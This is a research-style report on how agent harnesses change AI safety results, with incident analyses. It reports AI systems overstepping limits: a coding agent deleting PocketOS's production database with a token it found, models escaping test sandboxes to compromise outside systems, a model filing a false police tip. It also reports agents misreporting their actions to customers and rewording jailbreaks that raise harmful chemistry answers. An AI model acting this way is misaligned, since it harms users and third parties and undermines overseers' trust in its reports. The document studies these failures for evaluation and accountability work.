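The harness can greatly affect how well an agent works. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 tasks from the development of a real iPhone app. Each task describes a feature to add, and the agent solves it only if its code changes pass every check. Claude Opus 4.5 solved six tasks (12%) in Cursor, four in Claude Code, two in Codex and one (2%) in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

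The sixfold gap between Cursor and OpenCode rests on only five tasks. If the two harnesses were equally good and five tasks were solvable in just one of them, all five would favour the same harness about one time in 16. The checks cover only the text of the code changes and never run the app. Gertler and colleagues add that the comparison doesn't control for computing effort, although Opus 4.5 cost more per task in OpenCode ($9.33) than in Cursor ($3.50).

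Other comparisons had similar results. Gertler and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of a set of hard research tasks in a harness built for those tasks and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. In another, a package of changes to a harness raised the number of problems a model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

### Separating the model, the harness and the pair

A simple formula helps to show what a test of the model alone can miss:

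Score = average + model effect + harness effect + pair effect

The model effect is how far a model's scores are above or below the overall average, taken across all harnesses. The harness effect is the same for a harness, taken across all models. The pair effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is whatever remains for one particular combination. Four results from Tian and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic:

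| | Cursor | OpenCode | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Average for the harness | 7% | 4% | 5.5% |

The model Opus 4.5 and the harness Cursor each average 1.5 points above the overall 5.5%. If these two effects simply added together, Opus 4.5 in Cursor would score 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.5%. It scored 12%, so the specific pairing added 3.5 points, more than either the model or the harness did. Moving from Cursor to OpenCode lowers Opus 4.5's score by ten points but raises GPT-5.1's by four. Because so few tasks were solved, these figures are better as an illustration than as evidence about the products.

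When pair effects are large, evaluators have to test the combination of model and harness itself. If pair effects were always zero, a model that was safer than another in one harness would be safer by the same amount in every harness. Evaluators could then test each model in one harness, test each harness with one model, and work out the rest by addition.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this formula, with added terms for tasks, to 22 benchmarks of what agents can do. They estimated how well rankings would hold up under new test conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model–harness pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. On some benchmarks, therefore, the model rankings mostly reflected which harnesses the testers had used.

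Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can only rise to:

M / (M + P/h)

Here M is the variance of the model effects, P is the variance of the pair effects, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and P are equal and the testers use two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 0.67. With ten harnesses, the limit is 0.91. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited tasks on the harnesses tested would raise reliability by no more than about 0.1. However, these benchmarks measure ability, and the results could be different for safety.

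### A large safety study with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the safety of six models, each from a different company: GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered through a direct connection and in three simple harnesses, which gave 60,112 scored answers in total. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and most of the design before collecting the data.

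With a direct connection to the model, 75.9% of answers were safe. One harness let the model use a calculator, a notepad and a text search before answering. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the draft answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The third harness, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the replies. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

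The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Harnesses may still matter more than this comparison suggests. Much of the benchmark figure reflects differences in how hard the tests are, which don't help a company choose a harness. With a direct connection, for example, models passed 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The 0.5% also reflects a harness's average effect across models, so opposite changes in different models can cancel out.

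That happened on the sycophancy test. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across all five models with usable results was a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Someone who read only that average would expect map-reduce to make no difference to sycophancy in any model. Across the whole study, the differences between models were far too large to be due to chance.

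An average can also hide a trade-off within one harness. Some of the bias questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Adding the critic raised models' accuracy on these questions slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the text did contain the answer. In a hotel, a critic like this might stop the agent from guessing between two guests with the same surname, but might also stop it from changing bookings where the guest's identity was obvious.

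### When the harness changes the test

Part of the damage from map-reduce came from how the study measured safety. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras traced 150 questions, half of which had options, and found the options in only eight of the 423 requests sent to the separate copies of the model. The final step still had the whole question, but it had to choose an option using replies to requests that usually left the options out.

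Putting the options back removed much of the loss. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers with a direct connection, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when every copy received the options. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. For most of these models, then, missing information caused a large part of the drop, and that part isn't evidence that the harness weakened their safety training. Missing information could still cause harm in a real product. If the hotel's harness passed on the new date but left out the booking number, the model might well choose the wrong guest.

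The format of a question can affect a safety score even without a complicated harness. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones, while their scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% in multiple choice to 76.2% in open-ended form. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus 4.6 did better in open-ended form (75.0% to 60.0%).

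These gaps reflect differences in both question format and scoring method, because software checked the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The scoring method can greatly affect the results. If Gringras had used a keyword search instead of a language model to identify refusals, four of the study's five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

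The study has other limits. It used simple harnesses, and the models answered questions without acting on anyone's accounts or files. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. The map-reduce result held up without that model, though the loss shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### A simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (November 2026) tested agents working for an imaginary bank with a 40-section manual and 13 tools for actions such as refunding a fee or blocking a card. The tools always worked, so nothing stopped an agent from doing something the manual prohibited. Huyut wrote 39 situations, each in two wordings, with and without pressure from an impatient customer, which made 156 cases. Each of four open-weight models was run on every case in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes.

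In the pipeline harness, ordinary software looked up the relevant records and the model returned a list of actions. In the tool loop, the model requested one lookup or action at a time. Two variants of the loop made the model search for the relevant part of the manual, or added 80 harmless entries of customer history. In the last harness, a second copy of the model reviewed every action and message before it went ahead. The table shows how often the agents took every required action and no prohibited one:

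| Harness | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 93.6% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | 92.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Manual by search | 89.7% | 82.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Long history | 91.7% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | 92.3% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
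| Spread in points | 3.8 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 4.8 |

The averages differ by less than five points, but the Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the manual. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, Huyut's test of whether harnesses affect models differently gave a p-value of 0.07, which means that if harnesses affected every model alike, differences at least this uneven would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The study's evidence that the effect depends on the combination of model and harness is therefore suggestive, though the evidence that the harness affected the Qwen model is much stronger (p < 0.001).

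Some effects of changing the harness had a plausible explanation. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search missed the relevant part of the manual, compared with 10.3% when the search found it. Adding a reviewer, a second copy of the model, reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. But agents did equally badly on the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies made the same mistake in counting days. No harness solved that problem, so a test of the model alone could have found it.

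Huyut also compared what the agents did with what they told customers. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that it couldn't cancel it. A tester who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The rate was 41% in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. It sometimes corrected its date calculation only in the message.

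The 26% figure is approximate. Two language models identified the denials, and Huyut checked 100 episodes without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The customer's second message was written in advance and assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted some denials. The study used mid-sized models with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones might count days correctly. The result matters to banks because US supervisors' guidance on testing models currently leaves agents out.

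### Agents for chemistry and coding

Two studies from October 2026 found larger differences using harnesses built for real work. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and in five scientific harnesses. Over three attempts at each request, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests on its own and 72% in a harness called DrugAgent.

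That was the largest increase in the study. With the requests as written, the change was four points or less in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and harness. One harness, STELLA, never increased harmful answers to these requests, and another, DrugAgent, had no effect on the newest model, GPT-6-Luna. The differences grew when Lee and colleagues used software that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. This method worked on GPT-5.5 for 2% of requests without a harness and 38% to 60% with one. On GPT-5.2, which was already vulnerable to the method, one harness reduced the method's success rate by 20 points.

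Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They ran the rewording attack only once, and copies of GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, judged whether the answers were harmful. The main result for DrugAgent is still hard to attribute to chance, because GPT-5.2 answered about 35 more requests out of 50.

Coding agents can do damage that no one asked for, for example by installing malicious software they find in a project. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding harnesses on 212 tasks that contained such a risk. It paired each task with a harmless version and counted a safety result only if the agent could reliably complete that version, so that agents would not look safe just because they were incompetent.

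GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of the counted tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0% in Codex, though it completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both. For the other ten models, the harm rate differed by 6 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst harness. The rates are high partly because a task counted as harmful if the agent did harm in at least one of four runs. An agent with an independent 10% chance of doing harm in each run would score about 34%.

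Feng and colleagues suggest that instructions in the harness explain some of the harm. The Codex instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. The model's reasoning included the risk of exposing customer data and the option of stopping, but ended with the conclusion that the instruction to work independently ruled out asking for confirmation. Kimi-K3 then published the change. In another run with the same harness and instruction, it stopped.

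These instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Codex was not consistently the worst harness. GPT-5.5's rate was almost the same in Codex (70.4%) as in the minimal harness (68.4%), and Qwen3.8-Max did the most harm in Claude Code. Claude Code and Codex also ran with their permission checks switched off in the study, so a company that kept the checks on might see much less harm.

A harness can also make a model considerably safer. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and compromised other companies' systems. Gertler and colleagues report that, in a test OpenAI developed afterwards, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when they ran in a production harness with its normal instructions. The experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they show that a model's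 result without a harness is neither a worst case nor a best case.

### Why the studies disagree

One study suggests that changing an agent's harness does not always change its safety. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents damage projects, leak data or follow malicious instructions hidden in files. It judged 13 models by what happened to the project over 716 tasks, and even the best model caused a harmful violation in more than 54% of them. Huyut reports that the study found nearly identical rates in three harnesses. This evidence is stronger because the agents took real actions in a simulated workspace.

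The results are easier to reconcile if the harness usually has a modest effect and occasionally a very large one. Two of the harnesses in the study by Gringras barely changed the average, and most of the chemistry harnesses barely changed the response to plain requests. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was about nine points. The most striking figures, for DrugAgent and GLM-5.3, are the extremes of dozens of combinations, so they are a poor guide to what a typical customer should expect. But the exceptions can be severe, and nobody predicted them from the results for the model alone.

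Whether the model or the harness matters more depends largely on which models are compared. Within the minimal harness, Feng and colleagues found rates of harm from 19.8% for Qwen3.8-Max to 97.7% for Qwen3.5-4B, a much wider range than most changes of harness produced. Qwen3.5-4B did harm on at least 89% of counted tasks in all five harnesses, so a company could safely have ruled it out after testing it in any one of them. Huyut's four models were never more than 7.7 points apart in any one harness, and changing the harness changed their ranking. A test in one harness can therefore separate a dangerous model from a much safer one, but it is a poor way to choose between models with similar scores.

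### The cost of testing every configuration

A configuration also includes tools and permissions, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Four models, five harnesses, 20 sets of tools and five levels of permission make 4 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 configurations. Twenty sets of tools is a modest number, since five connections that a customer can switch on or off already make 32. Running Huyut's 156 cases on every configuration would take 312,000 episodes, a hundred times as many as the study included. At three minutes each, close to the median in the tests by Feng and colleagues, that is 15,600 hours, although many episodes could run at once.

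If there were no pair effects or other interactions, 4,836 episodes on 31 well-chosen configurations would be enough to estimate results for the other 1,969. Testing a random sample also takes fewer episodes than testing all 2,000 configurations, but it can miss rare problems. If 20 of the configurations were dangerous, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 36% of the time.

A hotel uses only one configuration, so it doesn't need to test 2,000. But if it tested 156 cases and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with that error rate would make about 190 mistakes in a year of 10,000 requests. The hotel would also have to repeat the tests whenever another company changed the configuration, as HubSpot did when it moved existing agents to a new model. The agent builder is better placed to run these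 tests for all its customers, but few builders publish safety tests of their agents.

Builders can reduce testing by moving some rules out of the model. Huyut recommends ordinary code for rules that depend on arithmetic, such as the 14-day limit. If the code blocks every late withdrawal, the limit holds whichever model the agent uses, and the builder can test the code separately. A check on the hotel's booking numbers could work the same way, provided the agent had no other route to the reservation system.

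### Why a few shared models make testing easier

Staufer and colleagues point out that dependence on a few models helps evaluators, who can study each model in far more depth than if every agent builder trained its own. A weakness they find once may matter to dozens of products. For example, the trouble with counting days appeared in all five of Huyut's harnesses.

Using fewer models also reduces the number of configurations to test. In the example above, each model adds 500 combinations of harness, tools and permissions, so cutting four models to one would reduce the total from 2,000 to 500. Those 500 would still need 78,000 episodes, because concentration among model providers does not reduce the number of combinations per model. Concentration saves the most work on faults that appear in every harness and the least on faults that depend on the combination.

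Hardy and colleagues estimate that evaluators could also cut the cost of reliably ranking models by up to 83% by using several different benchmarks instead of many tasks from one. That would help a builder choose a model to start from, but a good overall ranking could still fail to reveal that a model is dangerous when paired with a particular harness.

Testing the parts separately has the same weakness. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad, whose ingredients are easy to pick out, and a blended soup, where the problem may be the combination. They want audits of how components affect one another, in addition to tests of the model. They also think testing only the finished product is not enough, because it can reveal a bad result without showing how the parts produced it.

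### Independent assessors at the model companies

In late 2026, two model providers gave outside evaluators much closer access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

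These assessors work at companies that make both models and agents, so they could test Claude Code or Codex as a complete product if their scope allows it. Their access doesn't automatically extend to other companies' products. HubSpot isn't a party to OpenAI's agreements, for example, so those agreements can't require HubSpot to open the harness behind Breeze to an assessor, or require a hotel to reveal the permissions it has set. An assessor could buy a Breeze account and test the agent from outside, but would need HubSpot's cooperation to examine the harness.

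## Tracing a harmful action back to a cause

When testing misses a fault, people have to work out afterwards what went wrong, often using records from several companies. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Four companies were involved. Anthropic provided the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anysphere built the agent, Cursor. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, was the tool provider.

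### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software that customers don't use, when it hit a credential mismatch and couldn't log in. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the production database, which PocketOS's customers relied on, was deleted.

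The deletion seemed to have wiped the recent backups too. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, which let the rental companies work again, but the bookings and new customers added since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

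Many reports mention 30 hours of disruption, and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, calls it a "30-hour outage". In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone after the deletion without saying whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), so the newest bookings were missing for about two days.

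Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site all along. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes Cooper's reply that this shouldn't have been possible. If the restoration itself took only half an hour, an earlier start could have spared the rental companies most of Saturday's trouble.

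### The date and the evidence

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, although reports differ on the day. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and elsewhere in the post places it the day after 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. A Cybersecurity News report listed in the database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would also put the deletion on Saturday.

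Crane is the only source for much of the story, including the nature of the task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token, the safety rules PocketOS had given the agent, the nine seconds and the effects on customers. Railway confirms that it received a command to delete a production volume with a valid token stored on the user's machine, and that its system carried out the command immediately. Railway also says nobody told the agent to delete the database, but it presumably learned that from Crane.

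The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, and that this token had the widest access available, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the production database, but none of the limits Abdelwahab describes would restrict a token to changing domains, which was all Crane wanted the token for.

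Accounts also differ on how much access PocketOS gave the agent. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS let the agent have production-level access. Crane told critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The disagreement is partly about wording, since PocketOS didn't give the agent the token but left it where the agent could read it.

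### What the companies said

Railway responded within four days by letting customers undo any deletion for 48 hours and delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. Cooper blamed PocketOS's agent, calling it a "rogue customer AI", but acknowledged that the command had reached an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay.

Cursor and Anthropic said much less publicly, though they may have spoken to PocketOS privately. ABC News asked both for comment and printed no reply from either. Live Science had not yet heard back from Anthropic when it updated its story, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either company.

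Two journalists misidentified the company behind Cursor, which Anysphere makes. Leib describes it as Railway's code editor, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, writes that Anthropic operates it. A rental company that relied on Leib's article would have thought that Railway made the agent as well as hosting the database, and one that relied on Mallett's would have left out Anysphere.

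### Three tests for four companies

The first test, from Thompson, is whether the company's contribution was necessary to the harm. Blame also depends on whether the company could have foreseen this kind of harm and whether it could easily have prevented it.

| Company | Was its contribution necessary to the harm? | Could it have foreseen this kind of harm? | Could it have prevented it cheaply? |
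|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Yes: a delay would have made the deletion reversible | Yes: its dashboard already had a 48-hour delay | Yes: it added the delay within days |
| PocketOS | Yes: the agent used a token PocketOS had stored | Partly: Crane did not know the token's full powers | Probably: it could have moved the token or kept a separate backup |
| Anysphere | Yes: Cursor ran the command | Yes: it advertised guardrails for such commands | Unclear: this depends on the approval settings |
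| Anthropic | Yes: the model requested the deletion | In general terms | Probably not: changing a model's behaviour is costly and uncertain |

All four pass the first test, because a different choice by any one of them would have prevented the loss. Anthropic might object that another company's model would have made the same mistake in Cursor. Nobody has tested that, and even if it's true, Anthropic's model would still be a cause under Thompson's adjusted version of the test.

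The companies are easier to tell apart by whether they foresaw the harm and how easily they could have prevented it. Railway has the weakest excuse, because it had recognised the danger of accidental deletion and built a remedy but left one route without it. Cooper also said the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were in development before the incident. Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its service, and Crane notes that it had promoted its MCP server the day before the incident.

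PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. That wouldn't have stopped the deletion, but it would have shortened the disruption. Not knowing what the token could do partly excuses Crane, since Railway's page gave no clear warning. Ignorance is less of an excuse for the backups, because the warning was in the documentation, though Crane calls it "buried".

Anysphere's share of the blame is harder to judge without knowing how PocketOS had set up Cursor. Crane quotes documentation saying that Cursor's guardrails can stop commands that could destroy production systems, and says a member of the Cursor team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict agents. But Crane doesn't say in the post whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands or whether anyone had approved this one in advance. PocketOS would bear more of the blame if it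 had turned approval off, but Anysphere would owe a much fuller explanation if Cursor ran the command with approval on.

Anthropic trained a model that took a drastic step when it could have asked a question. The company surely knew that models sometimes do this, but it couldn't have known about this token or this database. Crane had chosen Opus 4.6 as the most capable model available, so switching to a better model wasn't an obvious precaution either. Retraining would have been the most expensive of the four remedies, but it might have protected far more customers.

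These judgements benefit from hindsight. The missing delay at Railway looks like an obvious gap after the accident, but before it, adding the delay was one of many improvements engineers could have spent their time on. That defence is weaker for Railway because its dashboard already had the same delay.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked and hadn't read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

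The reply is fairly good evidence of what was in the model's prompt, which probably included the rules it repeats, since Crane recognised them from Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own settings. It's much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question from someone who had just lost a database, and could produce a plausible explanation from the conversation whether or not it was true. Live Science points out that agents can also adjust what they write to please a user. Agents can misreport their actions too, as in Huyut's simulated bank, where some denied to customers things they had just done.

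In one of its admissions, the agent said it had broken a rule that, as quoted, didn't cover what it had done. The rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The agent reasonably argued that deleting a volume at Railway was worse, but that isn't a git command. Someone who took the confession at face value might conclude that the agent had ignored a clear instruction, when part of the problem may have been that nobody had written one for this situation.

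The reply also leaves out causes the model had no way to learn about. The model couldn't report that this route lacked the delay that Railway's dashboard had, or why Crane had created such a powerful token.

Investigators could check parts of the confession against a log. If the agent had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, the log would include a record of it. To learn which part of the configuration mattered, they could rerun the task in a copy of the system and change one thing at a time, such as removing the token or rewriting a rule. This takes many runs if the behaviour is rare. If the agent deleted the volume in 1% of runs, they would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to tell whether a change had made it less likely.

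### Automated failure attribution

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When from logs of failed tasks in 127 systems where several AI agents divide up the work. People designed some of these systems, and software designed the others. For 184 failures, human annotators recorded which agent was responsible, at which step it made the decisive error, and why.

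An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors meet this condition, only the earliest counts as decisive. This definition is close to the first of the three tests, with an added rule for breaking ties.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same answers by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was better for finding the agent, while going step by step was better for finding the error. With 184 cases, the margin of error on the 53.5% figure is about seven percentage points, but even about 60% would be too low for assigning blame. The models date from 2025 or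 earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Even if this method were more accurate, it would still look for causes only inside the log. At PocketOS there was apparently one agent, so the method would always trace the failure to Cursor's agent. The decisive step might be the agent's search for a token or its decision to delete a volume. Crane had earlier decided to store the token in that file, and Railway had earlier decided to leave an old route without a delay, but neither decision would appear in the agent's log. The method can help an engineer repair an agent, but it could mislead someone who wants to know which company should answer for the damage.

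Investigators also have to find the right log. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6.

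Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Finding the four known cases is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many others the scan missed. Anthropic could at least search the relevant records itself, whereas no single company held all the records of what happened at PocketOS.

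### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct an agent's action, investigators need to know what the model received, what it requested, what the harness did and who had allowed it. For a case like the one at PocketOS, the records would normally be spread out as follows:

| Item | Who would normally hold it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Anthropic; Anysphere would know which model Cursor requested | Whether the model had changed under the same name |
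| Full prompt, including rules and files | Anysphere; Anthropic for as long as it keeps prompts | Whether the safety rules reached the model |
| The model's replies and tool call requests | Anysphere and Anthropic | When the model first proposed the deletion |
| Commands run and their results | Cursor on PocketOS's machine; Railway for commands it received | Whether the harness changed or repeated a request |
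| Permissions | Railway for the token's powers; PocketOS for where it kept the token | Whether the agent could have done the same with a narrower token |
| Approvals | Cursor's settings and history | Whether a person had agreed to the command |

Two of these records, the full prompt and the approvals, could change the verdict on PocketOS and Anysphere. Crane could say only that the rules in the confession were "consistent with" Cursor's published ones, which suggests that Crane couldn't see the whole prompt. The approval record should also show whether the user approved the deletion itself or approved every command at the start of the session.

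The records also have to be matched with each other, which a shared reference number would make easier. Cursor could attach one to the original task and pass it on with every request, so that Anthropic's log of a reply and Railway's log of a command would carry the same number. Programmers already do this inside large systems to find out where a request failed. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data between companies, which would serve a similar purpose. The "AI bill of materials" that the House committee chairs want would list a product's components, but not what each one did in a particular case.

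### Identifying the agent

A tool provider often can't tell that a request came from an agent. Railway's system checked only the token, so it accepted the delete command as it would have accepted one from a person or a script. If PocketOS hadn't reported what happened, Railway might have taken the deletion for an ordinary one.

Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index publish stable identifiers, such as a fixed name that the agent sends with each web request. A website can recognise the agent by this name, but anyone can copy it. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. OpenAI signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that websites can use to check signatures but not to forge them. A valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's service and that nobody has altered the signed parts. It doesn't identify the user who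 set the task or show whether that user approved the step.

Signing wouldn't necessarily have helped Railway. The agent sent its command with curl, a common program for making web requests, which doesn't add a signature from Anysphere unless someone sets it up to. Railway now steers agents towards its MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent can reach and gives it a token that soon expires. This gives Railway a better record of which software is connected and limits what a stray token can do. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that an agent can't go rogue there because it has a fixed set of tools.

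### Objections to keeping more records

Detailed logs create risks for the people mentioned in them. A full log of a hotel's AI agent could include guests' names, travel dates and medical needs, held by companies the guests have never heard of. That is why HubSpot asks its AI suppliers to keep no data where possible. Logs can also expose access credentials. The delete command at PocketOS contained the access token, which both Crane and Railway removed before publishing the command. An unedited log would have given anyone who stole it the agent's powers. Harnesses can remove tokens and shorten personal details automatically, but an investigator may later need a detail they removed.

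Storage is usually cheap compared with review. At a hypothetical one cent per transcript, reading all 481 million in Anthropic's search would cost $4.8 million, while reading only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged would cost $92,000. A small company like PocketOS has far fewer transcripts but may have nobody to read them. It makes sense to keep the most detail for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and much less for routine lookups.

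Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold records. An agent builder may have spent months on its instructions, and a model's unpublished reasoning could help a competitor train a similar model. These concerns justify limiting who sees a log more than they justify not keeping one. Anysphere could, for example, show the relevant part to an independent investigator under a confidentiality agreement. It could also give PocketOS a digital fingerprint of the log at the time, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log later. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about Cursor's instructions, but PocketOS could use it to check whether the log it eventually saw was the original. Courts can sometimes order companies to hand over evidence, but only if it still exists.

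### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In another incident in 2026, a single company, Anthropic, held nearly all the information an investigator would need. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had been testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

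Anthropic provided the model, wrote the instructions and ran the trial. The instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". All three tests point to Anthropic. The harm would not have happened without the trial, false submissions were a foreseeable result of letting a model try out tasks on live websites, and the company could have blocked them by adding a rule to the harness. The police website may have made the form easy to submit, but a public tip line has to be easy to use.

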